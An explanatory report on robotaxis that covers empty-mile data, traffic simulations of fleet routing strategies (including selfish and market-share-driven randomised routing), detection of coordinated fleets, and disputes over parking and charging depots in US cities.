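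The New York study estimates that each percentage point of parked time lost adds 1.5% to a robotaxi's empty miles. The March 2026 filings give the same figure. Cars were parked 58% of the time and moving 42%, so one more point of movement adds about 2.4% to their waiting miles. Waiting miles made up 64% of empty miles that month, so empty miles rise by about 1.5%. If New York's crowded curbs cut parked time from 58% to 25%, empty miles would rise by about half, or roughly 62,000 miles a day according to Streetsblog NYC. The estimate assumes that a car without a parking space keeps driving as before. An operator with nearby lots could add fewer empty miles.

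Waymo commissioned a simulation of the same problem for a fleet of about 1,700 driverless cars in San Francisco. Autofleet, a fleet software company, reports that banning the cars from waiting at the curb raised their total daily driving by nearly 60%, or more than 200,000 kilometers (124,000 miles). Fleisher describes the same result as a cut of more than 60% in empty miles when curb waiting is allowed. The two percentages are consistent if the cars drive about 40% of their distance empty with curb waiting and a little over 60% without it. Kucera objects that nobody has banned curb waiting in San Francisco, so the simulation does not show that a new permit would reduce driving there. The simulation is more relevant to New York, where cars may find no space to wait.

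Millard-Ball (2019) predicted in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* that driverless cars would cruise or travel to distant spaces to avoid paying for parking downtown. This has happened only in part in Waymo's fleet. Cruising uses electricity, wears out the cars and risks a crash, and Waymo has lots where they can park. A privately owned driverless car with no lot nearby could still behave as he predicted.

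### Counting what a ride replaces

Empty miles are only one of three ways in which robotaxis change total traffic. Some rides are new trips, which people make because riding is easy. Others move from private cars, ride-hailing, transit or walking, and the effect on traffic depends on what the rider would otherwise have used. At the New York study's ratios, one occupied robotaxi mile changes total driving as follows:

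| Without the robotaxi, the rider would have | Miles driven before | Miles driven now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| driven a private car | 1.00 | 1.71 | +0.71 |
| taken an Uber or Lyft in New York | 1.49 | 1.71 | +0.22 |
| taken transit, walked or stayed home | 0 | 1.71 | +1.71 |

If half the rides came from ride-hailing, a quarter from private cars and a quarter from transit, walking or staying home, every 100 occupied miles would add about 72 miles of driving. No row in the table shows a reduction in driving. The table leaves out one exception, a parent who drives a child to school and returns alone. That car also travels half its distance without the person who needed the ride.

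A fleet can therefore replace many private cars without reducing traffic. In a commentary, Abdelhalim divides Waymo's 66.7 million California miles in 2025 by the 1,429 cars it had in the state that August. The result is almost 47,000 miles per car, roughly four times as far as the average California driver drives. Including empty miles, the cars carried an average of about 0.7 passengers in 2025, while a private car in the United States carries about 1.5 people, counting the driver.

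Measurements of ride-hailing give some evidence of how the three effects add up. *The Impact of Ride-Hailing on Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2019), by Alejandro Henao and Wesley Marshall, uses data from 416 rides that Henao gave as an Uber and Lyft driver around Denver, and a survey of 311 of his passengers about how they would have traveled otherwise. About 41% of his miles were empty. After accounting for the passengers' alternatives, they estimated that ride-hailing had led to about 83.5% more driving than if it had not existed. The sample covers only one driver's passengers, but his share of empty miles is close to Waymo's, so robotaxis whose riders would otherwise have traveled in the same ways would have a similar effect.

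### Giving households a chauffeur

Nobody can yet observe how people travel when they own a driverless car, so Mustapha Harb and colleagues used chauffeurs to simulate owning one. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), they gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area up to 60 hours of free chauffeur service in one week, and tracked their travel that week and in the weeks before and after. Participants could also send the chauffeur out alone, for example to run an errand. Vehicle miles rose by 83% in the chauffeur week, with the largest increases in evening and long-distance trips.

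*Glimpse of the Future* (Harb and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment, in which vehicle miles rose by 60% among 43 households around Sacramento. More than half of the increase came from trips with no household member in the car. Transit trips fell by 70%, ride-hailing trips by 55%, bicycle trips by 38% and walking trips by 10%. Within a week or two, the participants were both making new trips and switching from other ways of traveling.

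These percentages are probably much too high for robotaxis. The chauffeur was free, while robotaxi passengers pay for every ride, and participants may have used the service more because it would soon end. Robotaxi passengers also have no car to send on errands. The experiments are better evidence about private driverless cars, though they suggest that fares strongly affect how much people travel. As robotaxi fares fall, riders should behave more like Harb's households.

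### Simulations of whole cities

Robotaxis account for a tiny part of traffic today, so estimates for a city full of them must come from models. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reports that a University of Texas at Arlington review of 26 studies found a combined increase of about 6% in vehicle miles if American cities made a major shift to driverless cars. Sharing the cars did not remove the increase.

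Most of the differences between simulations come from whether strangers share rides and whether transit keeps running. In 2015 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, simulated Lisbon with shared driverless cars replacing every car and bus trip. With pooled rides and the metro still running, car travel rose by 6%, even though the city needed only about a tenth as many cars. Without the metro it rose by 22%. When each car carried one booking at a time, the increases were 44% with the metro and 89% without it. The simulation kept the number of trips the same, so the real increases could be larger if people travelled more.

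*Impacts of shared autonomous vehicles* (2021) also simulated replacing all private cars with a driverless fleet, with only one traveler allowed per car. It describes lower parking demand and more congestion as a trade-off. Because travelers do not share rides, each trip takes at least as many vehicle miles as before, plus the drive to the next rider.

Pooled driverless fleets look better when compared with shuttles instead of cars. In *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems*, driverless shuttles in the two parts of Atlanta generally covered fewer kilometers, and fewer empty ones, than shuttles with human drivers, who sometimes had to backtrack for requests they could not handle while driving. The savings came from better dispatching of rides that were already pooled, so they don't show that a pooled fleet would reduce traffic on streets now full of private cars.

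Real robotaxi riders share much less than these models assume. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's California trips consistently averaged about 1.4 passengers. Multi-passenger trips were mostly people traveling together, since Waymo doesn't match strangers. Current robotaxi service is therefore closest to the unpooled simulations, which show larger increases in traffic.

The increase will also be uneven across a city. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, note that fleets run for profit may concentrate in areas with high demand, which are often already congested. In Gao and colleagues' model, travel time on each street depends on the total number of cars, empty and hired, so an empty car slows traffic as much as a full one does. Hired cars then take longer to finish their trips, and the operator needs more cars to serve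 the same riders.

Older forecasts also expected the worst effects downtown. A 2018 study of Boston by the World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group, summarized in PVMI's *Autonomous Vehicles Could Worsen Urban Congestion, New Study Finds*, predicted that driverless cars would draw people away from transit and encourage short car trips in the center. Current fleets are too small to test that prediction, but ride-hailing offers partial evidence. New York's taxi and transport agencies found that ride-hailing had added tens of thousands of hours of vehicle travel a day in Manhattan south of 96th Street.

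After three years of commercial service and more than 150 million miles in California, Waymo's cars still drive 40% to 50% of their distance empty. David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog SF that people in the industry had assured him robotaxis would drive very few empty miles.

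## How a large fleet's route choices affect other drivers

A fleet operator can lengthen or shorten other people's trips by changing which roads its cars take, even if the cars drive no extra miles. Unlike a single driver, an operator that reroutes thousands of cars at once noticeably changes travel times for everyone on those streets, and other drivers then change their routes in response. Today's robotaxi fleets are far too small for this effect to show up in real traffic, so the evidence comes from mathematics and simulation.

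### User equilibrium and system optimum

Suppose everyone in a suburb drives downtown in the morning and can choose between two roads. The direct road takes x₁ hours, where x₁ is the share of the traffic that uses it, so it takes no time when empty and an hour when everyone is on it. The ring road takes 0.5 + x₂ hours, where x₂ is the share that uses the ring road.

If every driver takes the faster road, 0.75 of the traffic ends up on the direct road and 0.25 on the ring road. Both roads then take 45 minutes, and no driver can save time by changing route alone. This pattern is called the user equilibrium. The English mathematician John Wardrop argued in 1952 that planners should predict traffic this way, and they still do. In their graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) call equilibrium the key idea in working out which roads traffic will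 use.

The system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total travel time, puts 0.625 of the traffic on the direct road and 0.375 on the ring road. The direct road takes 37.5 minutes and the ring road 52.5, and the average falls to about 0.719 hours, or 43.1 minutes. Drivers won't keep to this split on their own, since anyone on the ring road could save almost 15 minutes by switching to the direct road. Researchers call the ratio of total travel time under free choice to the lowest possible total the price of anarchy. Here it is 0.75 / 0.719, so total travel time is about 4% higher when drivers choose their own routes.

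### The delay a fleet causes itself

A lone driver comparing roads counts only each road's delay d, the time it takes to drive. An operator that already has f cars on a road also counts the time one more car would add to their trips. Each of them would slow by d′, the rate at which the road's delay rises with traffic, so the operator counts d + f·d′. A planner who cared about everyone would count d + x·d′, where x is all the traffic on the road.

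As the fleet's share of traffic grows, f gets closer to x. The optimistic argument for large fleets is therefore that an operator controlling every car would reach the system optimum out of self-interest.

In the two-road example, though, a fleet that minimizes its own travel time doesn't change the total traffic on either road until it holds half of all traffic, because another driver takes the place of each car it moves off the direct road. Here d′ is 1 on both roads. While other drivers use both roads, the two delays stay equal, so the operator does best by putting the same number of cars on each. A fleet with 20% of the traffic sends 0.1 to each road. The other drivers then split into 0.65 and 0.15, which keeps the totals at 0.75 and 0.25.

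When the fleet has 50% of the traffic, it puts half its cars on each road, and all the other drivers take the direct road. If a larger fleet moves more cars to the ring road, no independent drivers are left there to switch back to the direct road and cancel the effect. Total travel time starts to fall, but it reaches its minimum only when the fleet has all the traffic.

The table compares this fleet with one that minimizes everyone's travel time, in minutes per trip:

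| Fleet's share of traffic | Fleet minimizes its own time: fleet cars | Other drivers | Fleet minimizes everyone's time: fleet cars | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| 75% | 44.4 | 41.3 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 43.1 | – | 43.1 | – |

When the fleet makes up 75% of the traffic and minimizes its own travel time, it saves its riders about 40 seconds each. Other drivers save almost four minutes, because some of the fleet's cars take the slow road and no other cars do. An operator that competes with private cars for customers may not want that result.

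The fleet that minimizes everyone's total travel time needs a much smaller share. It starts to help at 25% and reaches the optimum at 37.5%, but at that point all its cars are on the ring road, and its riders spend 52.5 minutes on a trip that takes everyone else 37.5 minutes. Below 25%, other drivers' route choices cancel its effect too. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) also finds that when only a few driverless cars try to relieve congestion, the responses of self-interested drivers can limit or cancel what they achieve. Who does the routing matters less. According to *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026), a central planner produces the same traffic as many cars that each try to minimize total travel time on their own, at least when travel time on each road rises more steeply as the road fills.

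Thresholds like the one at 50% are common. Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for traffic between one origin and one destination in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*. If a fleet of a certain size uses only routes that other drivers also use, then any smaller fleet leaves the traffic on every road exactly as it would be with no fleet.

To see why, suppose some of the larger fleet's cars become independent but keep their routes. The traffic on each road stays the same, so the independent drivers are still on the fastest routes. The fleet is now smaller but divides its cars among the roads in the same proportions, so it has no reason to move them either. In an example with three routes, the threshold is about 25% of the traffic.

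Toso and colleagues also prove that a growing fleet never raises total travel time where routes share no roads, under fairly mild conditions on how delay rises with traffic. Total time did not rise in a test network with overlapping routes either, but they could not prove that this holds for all such networks.

### Fleets that make traffic worse

Those proofs assume that everyone travels between the same two places. In a real city they don't, and a self-interested fleet can then make things worse.

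Suppose 400 cars from a suburb can reach downtown by a bypass or by Main Street, while 1,600 local cars have to use Main Street. Main Street takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The bypass takes 14 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars. If drivers choose their routes independently, 300 suburban cars take the bypass and 100 take Main Street, and both roads take 17 minutes.

Suppose one fleet now runs all 400 suburban cars. With traffic counted in hundreds of cars, d + f·d′ is 17 + 3 = 20 on the bypass and 17 + 1 = 18 on Main Street, so the operator moves 50 cars to Main Street. The bypass then takes 16.5 minutes and Main Street 17.5. The fleet saves 50 minutes of driving in total, but the local drivers lose 800. The best plan for everyone together would move cars the other way, putting all 400 on the bypass. The operator moves cars to Main Street because most of the people this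 delays are not its customers.

In *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, Battifarano and Qian (2023) find that a fleet with a small share of traffic can raise total travel time, while one above a critical size lowers it. They call this the fleet optimality paradox. They calculate that the smallest self-interested fleet that could bring a network to the system optimum is 33% of all vehicles in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a small network that researchers often use for tests, and 83% in Pittsburgh.

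In the Pittsburgh solution, the fleet's cars gather on highways and major roads. For most pairs of origin and destination, either every traveler belongs to the fleet or none does. A real operator can't choose its customers this way, so it would probably need an even larger share.

### What happened when a fleet replaced some drivers

The drivers in these proofs always find the fastest road, whereas *Social impact of CAVs* (connected and autonomous vehicles; Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) simulates drivers with habits and preferences. Every day, 1,000 drivers cross a river by one of two routes. When empty, Route A takes 5 minutes and Route B takes 15, but Route A has a capacity of 500 cars and Route B has a capacity of 800. Drivers estimate each route's travel time from their own past trips, giving the latest trip a weight of 20%. Each driver also has a fixed preference for one of the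 routes, and chooses at random one day in ten.

On day 200, the researchers replaced part of the drivers with a centrally routed fleet, which drives like everyone else but assigns its cars to routes together. They then compared travel times on days 301 to 400 with those on days 101 to 200, for five possible fleet goals:

| Fleet's goal | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shortest time for its own cars | Fleet gains, other drivers lose | Both gain, other drivers more |
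| Social: shortest total time for everyone | Fleet loses, other drivers gain | Traffic reaches the system optimum, and with a very large fleet both gain |
| Altruistic: shortest time for other drivers | Fleet loses, other drivers gain | Fleet loses heavily, and traffic as a whole is very inefficient |
| Malicious: longest time for other drivers | Fleet gains, other drivers lose | Traffic swings from day to day, and everyone can lose |
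| Disruptive: longest time for other drivers at a limited cost to itself | Fleet gains, other drivers lose | Traffic swings from day to day, and everyone can lose |

The small selfish fleet gains here, although it gained nothing in the two-road example. Some human drivers prefer the longer route or choose at random, which leaves route A less crowded than it would be at user equilibrium. Under the simulation's formulas, about two thirds of the human drivers should settle on A, and A should stay roughly four minutes faster than B. A small selfish fleet sends all its cars down A, filling the spare room and slowing the drivers already there. When the researchers weakened the human drivers' personal preferences, so that they chose the faster route more reliably, a selfish fleet improved travel times for both groups.

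The outcome for other drivers changed at a fleet share of around 25%. Cars in a larger fleet on route A mostly delay each other, so the operator moves some to route B, which benefits the human drivers who stay on A. When the fleet includes all 1,000 cars, the selfish operator sends about 60% to A, which is the system optimum. Travel times are still unequal, at about 12 minutes on A and almost 19 on B according to the formulas.

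The 25% figure applies only to moderate traffic. In light traffic, a selfish fleet of any size gained at other drivers' expense, and the larger the fleet, the more they lost. Near gridlock, joining the fleet made little difference to a driver because no faster route was left.

The simulated operator knows exactly how many human drivers will take each route that day before it sends out its own cars, which no real operator knows. Jamróz and colleagues argue that real fleets might still do better than the simulated one, because a city has far more than two routes to exploit and real drivers are less consistent. They concede that real drivers may also have better information than simulated drivers, who learn only from their own trips.

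### Cars that learn their own routes

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) did not assume a perfect forecast. The study simulated 1,200 drivers on the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with three possible routes for each of four trips. It then replaced 377 of the drivers with driverless cars that learned their routes by trial and error. Each car learned on its own, without a dispatcher, and saw only which routes other cars on the same trip had taken in the previous few minutes.

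The table gives the change in average travel time under four of the six goals that the researchers tried:

| What each car tried to do | Driverless cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut its own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Cut its own time and that of the other driverless cars | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Cut everyone's time | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human drivers' time | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

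The driverless cars made up 31% of the traffic in Csömör, more than the 25% at which human drivers began to gain in the river-crossing simulation, but human drivers' trips still took 0.7% longer overall. That is probably a second or two, since trips there take one to three minutes on empty roads. Human drivers lost time on some trips and saved time on others.

In the experiment, cars that tried to cut everyone's travel time slowed traffic down instead. One car's choice barely changes the average travel time of hundreds of others, so each car probably got little feedback to learn from. A central dispatcher would not have this problem because it assigns all its cars together. The experiment is therefore better evidence about many separate driverless cars than about a single fleet.

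### Routing at random to win customers

A new operator may care more about market share than about travel time. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos in our cities*, modeled how such an operator might route its cars. In their model, everyone owns a self-driving car and can either choose their own route or join a fleet whose operator chooses it.

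The main example has two identical roads, each with a travel time of 1 + x, where x is the share of traffic on that road. Time in a fleet car feels 0.7 times as long to the nine in ten drivers who like automated driving, and 1.3 times as long to the one in ten who dislike it.

If the operator splits the cars evenly, every trip takes 1.5. A reluctant driver experiences this as 1.95 and so stays out of the fleet. No other fixed split helps, because a reluctant driver can always take the faster road without joining the fleet.

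Now suppose the operator tosses a coin each morning to decide which road gets 90% of the cars and which gets 10%. Reluctant drivers always get the emptier road, where a trip takes 1.1 and feels like 1.43. The enthusiasts get the crowded road, where it takes 1.9 and feels like 1.33. Anyone who leaves the fleet has to guess which road is crowded that day, and faces an average trip of 1.5. Everyone therefore does better inside the fleet, and the operator has the whole market. The average trip takes 1.82 instead of 1.5, about 21% longer.

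An operator could reach this point in stages. It first routes its cars as people would have driven, and the 90% who like automated driving join. Next, it sends all its cars down one randomly chosen road each day. An independent driver's trip still takes 1.5 on average, but the driver can no longer tell in advance which road will be faster. Finally, it offers the remaining drivers the empty road, and they join too.

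Random routing also makes it hard to plan a departure. Suppose a driver considers a minute of lateness twice as bad as a minute of waiting after an early arrival. If each road is crowded half the time, this driver should allow time for a crowded road every day, and will arrive far too early on about half of trips. Including the waiting time, the expected cost of driving independently rises from 1.5 to 1.9. Ordinary accidents and roadworks rarely have this effect, because in the model this driver allows for the worst case only when it happens more than a third of the time.

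The scheme works only if independent drivers don't know which road is crowded. A driver with a live traffic map would see the jam and take the other road, where the trip takes 1.1. That is less than even the enthusiasts' 1.33, so the enthusiasts would start to leave the fleet too. Most drivers already have such a map on their phones. It can't show a jam before it forms, but it would soon show a road with nine times the traffic of its neighbor. An operator might still succeed if it also controlled the map. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google Maps, though none of these studies offers evidence that it routes cars this way.

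### Competing fleets

*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) adds competition by having 200 simulated drivers choose, each day for 300 days, between driving independently and joining one of up to two fleets. There are again two identical roads. The fleets promise each driver a travel time, and a driver trusts a fleet less after trips that take longer than promised.

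A single fleet that randomized its routes won more drivers than one that split its cars evenly. The most successful method calculated how often each rider needed the faster road to stay content. With two fleets, randomizing did slightly better than even splitting, but a fleet that randomized did not always beat a rival that did the same. A fleet that kept splitting its cars evenly could not compete with one that randomized, so competition alone might push both toward randomizing. Average travel times rose and varied widely from day to day.

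Operators also gained from dishonest promises, and did best when they promised travel times much shorter than they could deliver. The advantage soon faded for fleets that split evenly but lasted for those that randomized.

Randomizing was no longer attractive when an operator's payoff also depended on the average travel time of all traffic. Once the two goals had about equal weight, a fleet that split its cars evenly could compete again. But operators in this model earn money from traffic taxes in proportion to their number of users, which no existing robotaxi service does. The independent drivers also choose routes based on past averages, without live traffic information, so the objection about traffic maps still applies.

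### How close real fleets are to these conditions

Real fleets are far smaller than those in these models. In most of the examples, a fleet's effect on total traffic begins or changes direction when the fleet makes up about 25% to 50% of traffic, and in Pittsburgh it would need 83% to reach the optimum. Waymo drives about 0.04% of the miles in California. Based on the 2017 estimate, an operator that replaced all ride-hailing in San Francisco would have roughly 15% of vehicle trips within the city. In the river-crossing simulation, a selfish fleet of that size can gain at other drivers' expense but is too small for everyone to benefit. A fleet could pass these thresholds sooner at a particular place and time, such as on the streets around a stadium after a concert.

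The models also simplify the roads. Most have two or three routes, and they usually calculate travel time from the number of cars alone, ignoring traffic lights, double-parked vans and queues that spill back into the previous junction. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski ran one small test in a detailed traffic simulator, and randomizing attracted more drivers there too, but the test had 150 cars on two roads with stop signs, which is much simpler than a city.

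No robotaxi operator has announced any of the goals in these studies, and an operator has reasons not to adopt some of them. For example, passengers would notice if they regularly spent 52 minutes on a trip that took their neighbors 37. But there are reasons to expect operators to do some routing for the fleet's benefit, since shorter average trips let the same cars carry more riders. Passengers who can read or work on the way may not mind a slightly slower road. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, and an operator could send empty cars on slower routes without drawing complaints.

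Battifarano and Qian point out that other companies already put the group ahead of the individual. At many airports, Uber passengers walk to a parking garage instead of meeting their driver at the curb, which is slower for each of them but saves time overall. To save fuel, Google Maps sends some drivers along routes that it labels as slower. A navigation app with enough users also counts as a fleet in these models, and it could reach the critical sizes long before any robotaxi company does.

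### Detecting coordinated routing

A city can recognize most robotaxis by sight, but it can't see which private cars are following the same instructions. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, examined whether ordinary traffic counts are enough to work this out. They assume that the city knows the total traffic on every route and the fleet's size and goal, but not which routes the fleet's cars take.

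Traffic counts are enough for a city to work out how a selfish fleet splits its cars between roads. In the example of the direct road and the ring road, once human drivers have chosen their routes for the day, the operator arranges its cars so that d + f·d′ is the same on both roads. If the city counts 0.7 of the traffic on the direct road and 0.3 on the ring road, then 0.7 + f₁ must equal 0.8 + f₂, so the fleet has 0.1 more on the direct road than on the ring road. If the fleet makes up 0.4 of all traffic, it must have 0.25 on the direct road and 0.15 on the ring road.

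Jamróz and Kucharski prove that, under mild conditions on how delays rise, there is at most one such answer if the fleet gives its own travel time more weight than other drivers' time. The result covers the selfish, malicious and disruptive fleets from the river-crossing simulation.

The method fails for fleets that aim to help everyone. A large enough social fleet brings the totals to 0.625 and 0.375 however the human drivers divide between the routes, so the counts are the same every day. This failure matters less, because a city has little reason to look for a fleet that is improving its traffic.

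The larger problem is that the city must know the operator's goal in advance. An operator that wanted to hide its routing would be unlikely to publish that goal, and if the city assumed the wrong one, it would draw the wrong conclusion from the same counts.

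## Parking, depots and urban sprawl

Driverless cars could change a city's use of land in two opposite ways. The economist Issi Romem, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How will driverless cars change our cities?* (2013), predicted that cities would spread because easier travel makes distant land worth living on. Romem also predicted that buildings would no longer need parking next door, because a car could drop off its passengers and go elsewhere, which would free valuable land in the center.

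American cities have a lot of parking land that could be freed for other uses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles, urban deployment, and welfare effects*, cite an estimate that parking takes up 20% of the land in city centers on average, and 39% in Arlington, Texas.

### From fewer cars to fewer spaces

Researchers usually estimate the saving in parking by simulating a day of trips and counting the spaces that the cars need. *Estimating savings in parking demand using shared vehicles for home-work commuting* (2017) does this for commuters. Everyone starts the day with one space at home and none at work. A car arriving at work takes a free space if there is one, and the program adds a space only if there isn't. In the shared version, the program also adds a car only when no free car can take the next commuter. Some of the saving therefore comes from sharing spaces, which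 ordinary cars could do too, since a worker can park in a space that a resident left that morning.

The arithmetic is simple. If each shared car replaces r private cars, each private car needs k spaces and each shared car needs s, then each shared car saves

r × k − s spaces.

A commuter's car needs two parking spaces, one at home and one at work. A shared car that replaces four commuter cars and needs one space itself saves 4 × 2 − 1 = 7 spaces. If it replaces ten, it saves 19.

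Wenwen Zhang and Subhrajit Guhathakurta simulated shared driverless cars on Atlanta's street network in 2017 and got a similar figure, more than 20 spaces per car. The shared cars served 5% of trips and cut the city's parking by 4.5%, according to the review in *Impacts of shared autonomous vehicles*. An earlier simulation by Zhang and others, of an imaginary city with a grid of streets, found a cut of up to 90%. The people who switched in Atlanta also needed roughly 90% less parking than before, since 4.5% is nine tenths of 5%.

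In the International Transport Forum's Lisbon simulation, pooling mattered much less for parking than for traffic. The fleet could replace nearly eight in ten cars without pooled rides or the metro, and about nine in ten with both. In every scenario, Lisbon could remove all its on-street parking, which took up almost 20% of the street area between the curbs.

Commuting gives a smaller parking saving. *Enhanced Mobility With Connectivity and Automation* (2019), a review, reports that parking for home-to-work trips fell by up to 50% in simulation, while vehicle miles rose by less than 2%. The saving is probably smaller because commuters travel at the same hours, so one car can carry only a few of them in turn.

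*Impacts of shared autonomous vehicles* points out that many of these simulations use invented trips or streets, or cover only one neighborhood. The simulations also generally assume that people who switch get rid of their cars. If the four households in the example keep theirs and leave them at home, only the spaces at work become free, and the shared car saves 4 − 1 = 3 spaces instead of 7. There is still little evidence on whether households do give up their cars.

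### Cruising to avoid the parking fee

A city can also need less parking because cars keep moving instead of parking. Millard-Ball considers a driverless car that has just dropped its owner off downtown. It can park in a paid space, look for free street parking farther out, go home, or circle until the owner calls. He told Digital Trends that circling costs about 50 cents an hour, including electricity and wear, less than parking costs even in a small town.

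The figure is so low because cruising cars move slowly, and most of the cost of driving depends on distance. Owners would therefore save money if their cruising cars slowed one another down, and Millard-Ball uses game theory to argue that the cars could end up creating congestion without any agreement among their owners. In his simulation of downtown San Francisco, driverless cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within the center. Existing trips become longer as cars cruise or drive to distant spaces, and people make new trips by car because the effective cost of parking falls by 90%.

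Brad Templeton, who advised Google's self-driving project in its early years, disagrees. In *No, cars won't circle around in traffic to avoid paying for parking* (2019), he objects that the argument depends on cars averaging less than 2 miles an hour, which is illegal and difficult, and that an hour of such driving probably costs quite a bit more than 50 cents.

His first objection changes the result a lot. Fifty cents an hour at 2 miles an hour is 25 cents a mile. At 12 miles an hour, that comes to $3 an hour, or $24 for an eight-hour workday. Downtown parking costs about the same. A San Francisco garage pictured by Mission Local (2026) advertised it for $25 on a sidewalk sign. So at normal speeds, cruising roughly breaks even in an expensive center and loses money almost everywhere else.

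A fleet operator has less reason to cruise than a private owner, partly because its slow empty cars would delay its own paying riders. But it has the same reason as anyone to use free street parking. In June 2026, residents of Westchester, in Los Angeles, complained that idle Waymo cars were parking on their blocks at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). Similarly, shared cars in the Atlanta simulation moved from downtown to poorer neighborhoods next to it when they had to pay to park.

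### What a fleet needs instead

A building served by robotaxis needs curb space for pick-ups and drop-offs. If 600 office workers arrive by robotaxi within an hour and each drop-off takes a minute, they occupy ten spaces on average, and the building needs extra spaces for the busiest minutes. If the same people drove themselves, they would need 600 spaces all day.

The fleet also needs somewhere to park overnight. *Self-driving cars will change cities* (Zakharenko, 2016) uses an estimate of 325 parked cars per hectare. At that density, a fleet of 6,000 cars, roughly what the San Francisco region would have under Waymo's expansion plan, would cover about 18 hectares (46 acres) if all of them parked on open ground at once.

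Depots also need enough electricity to charge many cars at once. The battery in a Waymo Jaguar holds about 90 kilowatt-hours, so refilling three quarters of it in an hour takes nearly 70 kilowatts. Thirty cars charging together at that rate would draw about 2 megawatts, about as much as 1,700 average American homes. An ordinary parking garage is unlikely to have a grid connection that large, so the utility may have to install new equipment before a depot can open.

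All this is much less land than private cars use, but a depot needs one large site, and the space freed from private cars would be in small pieces, in driveways, office garages and along curbs. The site also needs to be near riders, because cars travel empty between the depot and their riders. A depot can be busiest after midnight, when few riders want cars and neighbors are asleep.

### Neighbors against depots

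The longest dispute so far is in Santa Monica, California. In November 2024, Waymo began charging cars at two lots on Broadway run by the charging company Voltera Power. Neighbors complained about reversing beeps, humming, flashing lights, alley traffic and workers talking at night. In court papers, they compared the conditions to living in a "mini-Las Vegas" (Casuso, 2026, *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations*).

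In November 2025 Santa Monica's city council voted 6–0 to order Waymo's charging lots shut from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. Waymo kept them open and sued in December, and the city countersued a week later. Hall (2026), in *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*, reports Waymo's argument that its 2023 permits explicitly allowed charging around the clock and that state law limits how far cities can interfere with charging stations. The company had also changed its software to quiet the beeping and switch off the cars' lights while they charged, put up barriers and restricted vacuuming at night.

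Judge Bradley Phillips accepted that both sides had tried, but found that their efforts had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance". On July 27, 2026 he barred overnight work on the lots until the trial. He reasoned that Waymo could still offer night rides with cars charged during the day. Waymo can do this, but its cars miss more fares when they charge during the day than when they charge at night.

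In September an appeals court allowed the lots to resume operating at night. Hall (2026), in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, writes that the court overturned the injunction, but the order he quotes only suspends it during the appeal. No court has yet decided whether the lots are a nuisance.

Santa Monica is also moving to lease parking to a robotaxi company. *Santa Monica Moves Forward with Zoox Robotaxi Parking Agreement* (Hall, 2026) reports that in October the city council authorized talks to let Zoox park up to 150 cars at the main library and other city sites for more than $500,000 a year, or a little over $9 per car per day if all 150 are there. A city that owns the site can write limits on noise and hours into the lease instead of having to prove a nuisance in court.

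In November 2025 San Francisco's Planning Commission approved Tesla's plan for a depot in a 96-space public garage at 825 Sansome Street, with 30 private fleet chargers on the upper floor and 18 public ones at street level. Teamsters Local 665, whose members work in such garages, appealed, and eight of the city's eleven supervisors backed a hearing. Tesla then withdrew, citing "significant building constraints unrelated to the appeal", according to Mission Local. The Board of Supervisors still overturned the approval in February 2026, but its *Disapproving Conditional Use Authorization* (2026) gives only Tesla's withdrawal as the reason, so the case does not settle whether another operator may convert a public garage.

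On December 2, 2026, the Las Vegas city council unanimously approved a robotaxi service yard in the Arts District, with conditions that include money for public art and a pedestrian walkway (The Las Vegas Focal, *Las Vegas Council Greenlights Robotaxi Yard in Arts District*, 2026). Local business owners had argued that a gated yard would be a "dead zone" in an area that people visit on foot (The Las Vegas Focal, *Arts District Businesses to City Council*, 2026), but the lot had long been vacant, which weakened their case.

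Most of these fights happened one site at a time, under rules that cities wrote before robotaxis existed. Culver City, next to Los Angeles, is considering zoning rules for any site that charges, maintains or stores a fleet of three or more driverless vehicles (MyNewsLA, *Culver City Eyes Regulations as Autonomous Vehicle Fleets Expand*, 2026).

### Who decides what freed land becomes

A city usually controls its curbs, so it can turn unused parking lanes into bus lanes, bicycle lanes, wider sidewalks or pick-up zones, but rarely into homes. Garages and lots mostly belong to private owners, who will choose the most profitable use that the zoning allows. Many American cities require new buildings to have a minimum number of parking spaces, which can keep land as parking even when the spaces are empty. San Francisco dropped its minimums in 2018, and a 2022 California law bars most such minimums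 near major transit stops.

Without those rules, a site will still go to housing only if that is the owner's best offer. In January 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that some owners were leasing sites intended for housing as robotaxi charging lots, in place of hundreds of proposed homes. Waymo rented most of the sites, according to SFist (2025). Planetizen's *Robotaxi Charging Lots Could Complicate San Francisco Housing Development* (2025) adds that chargers are expensive and need a Planning Commission hearing, so they probably don't suit a developer who only wants income until building becomes affordable again. An owner who does install them is likely to keep them for years.

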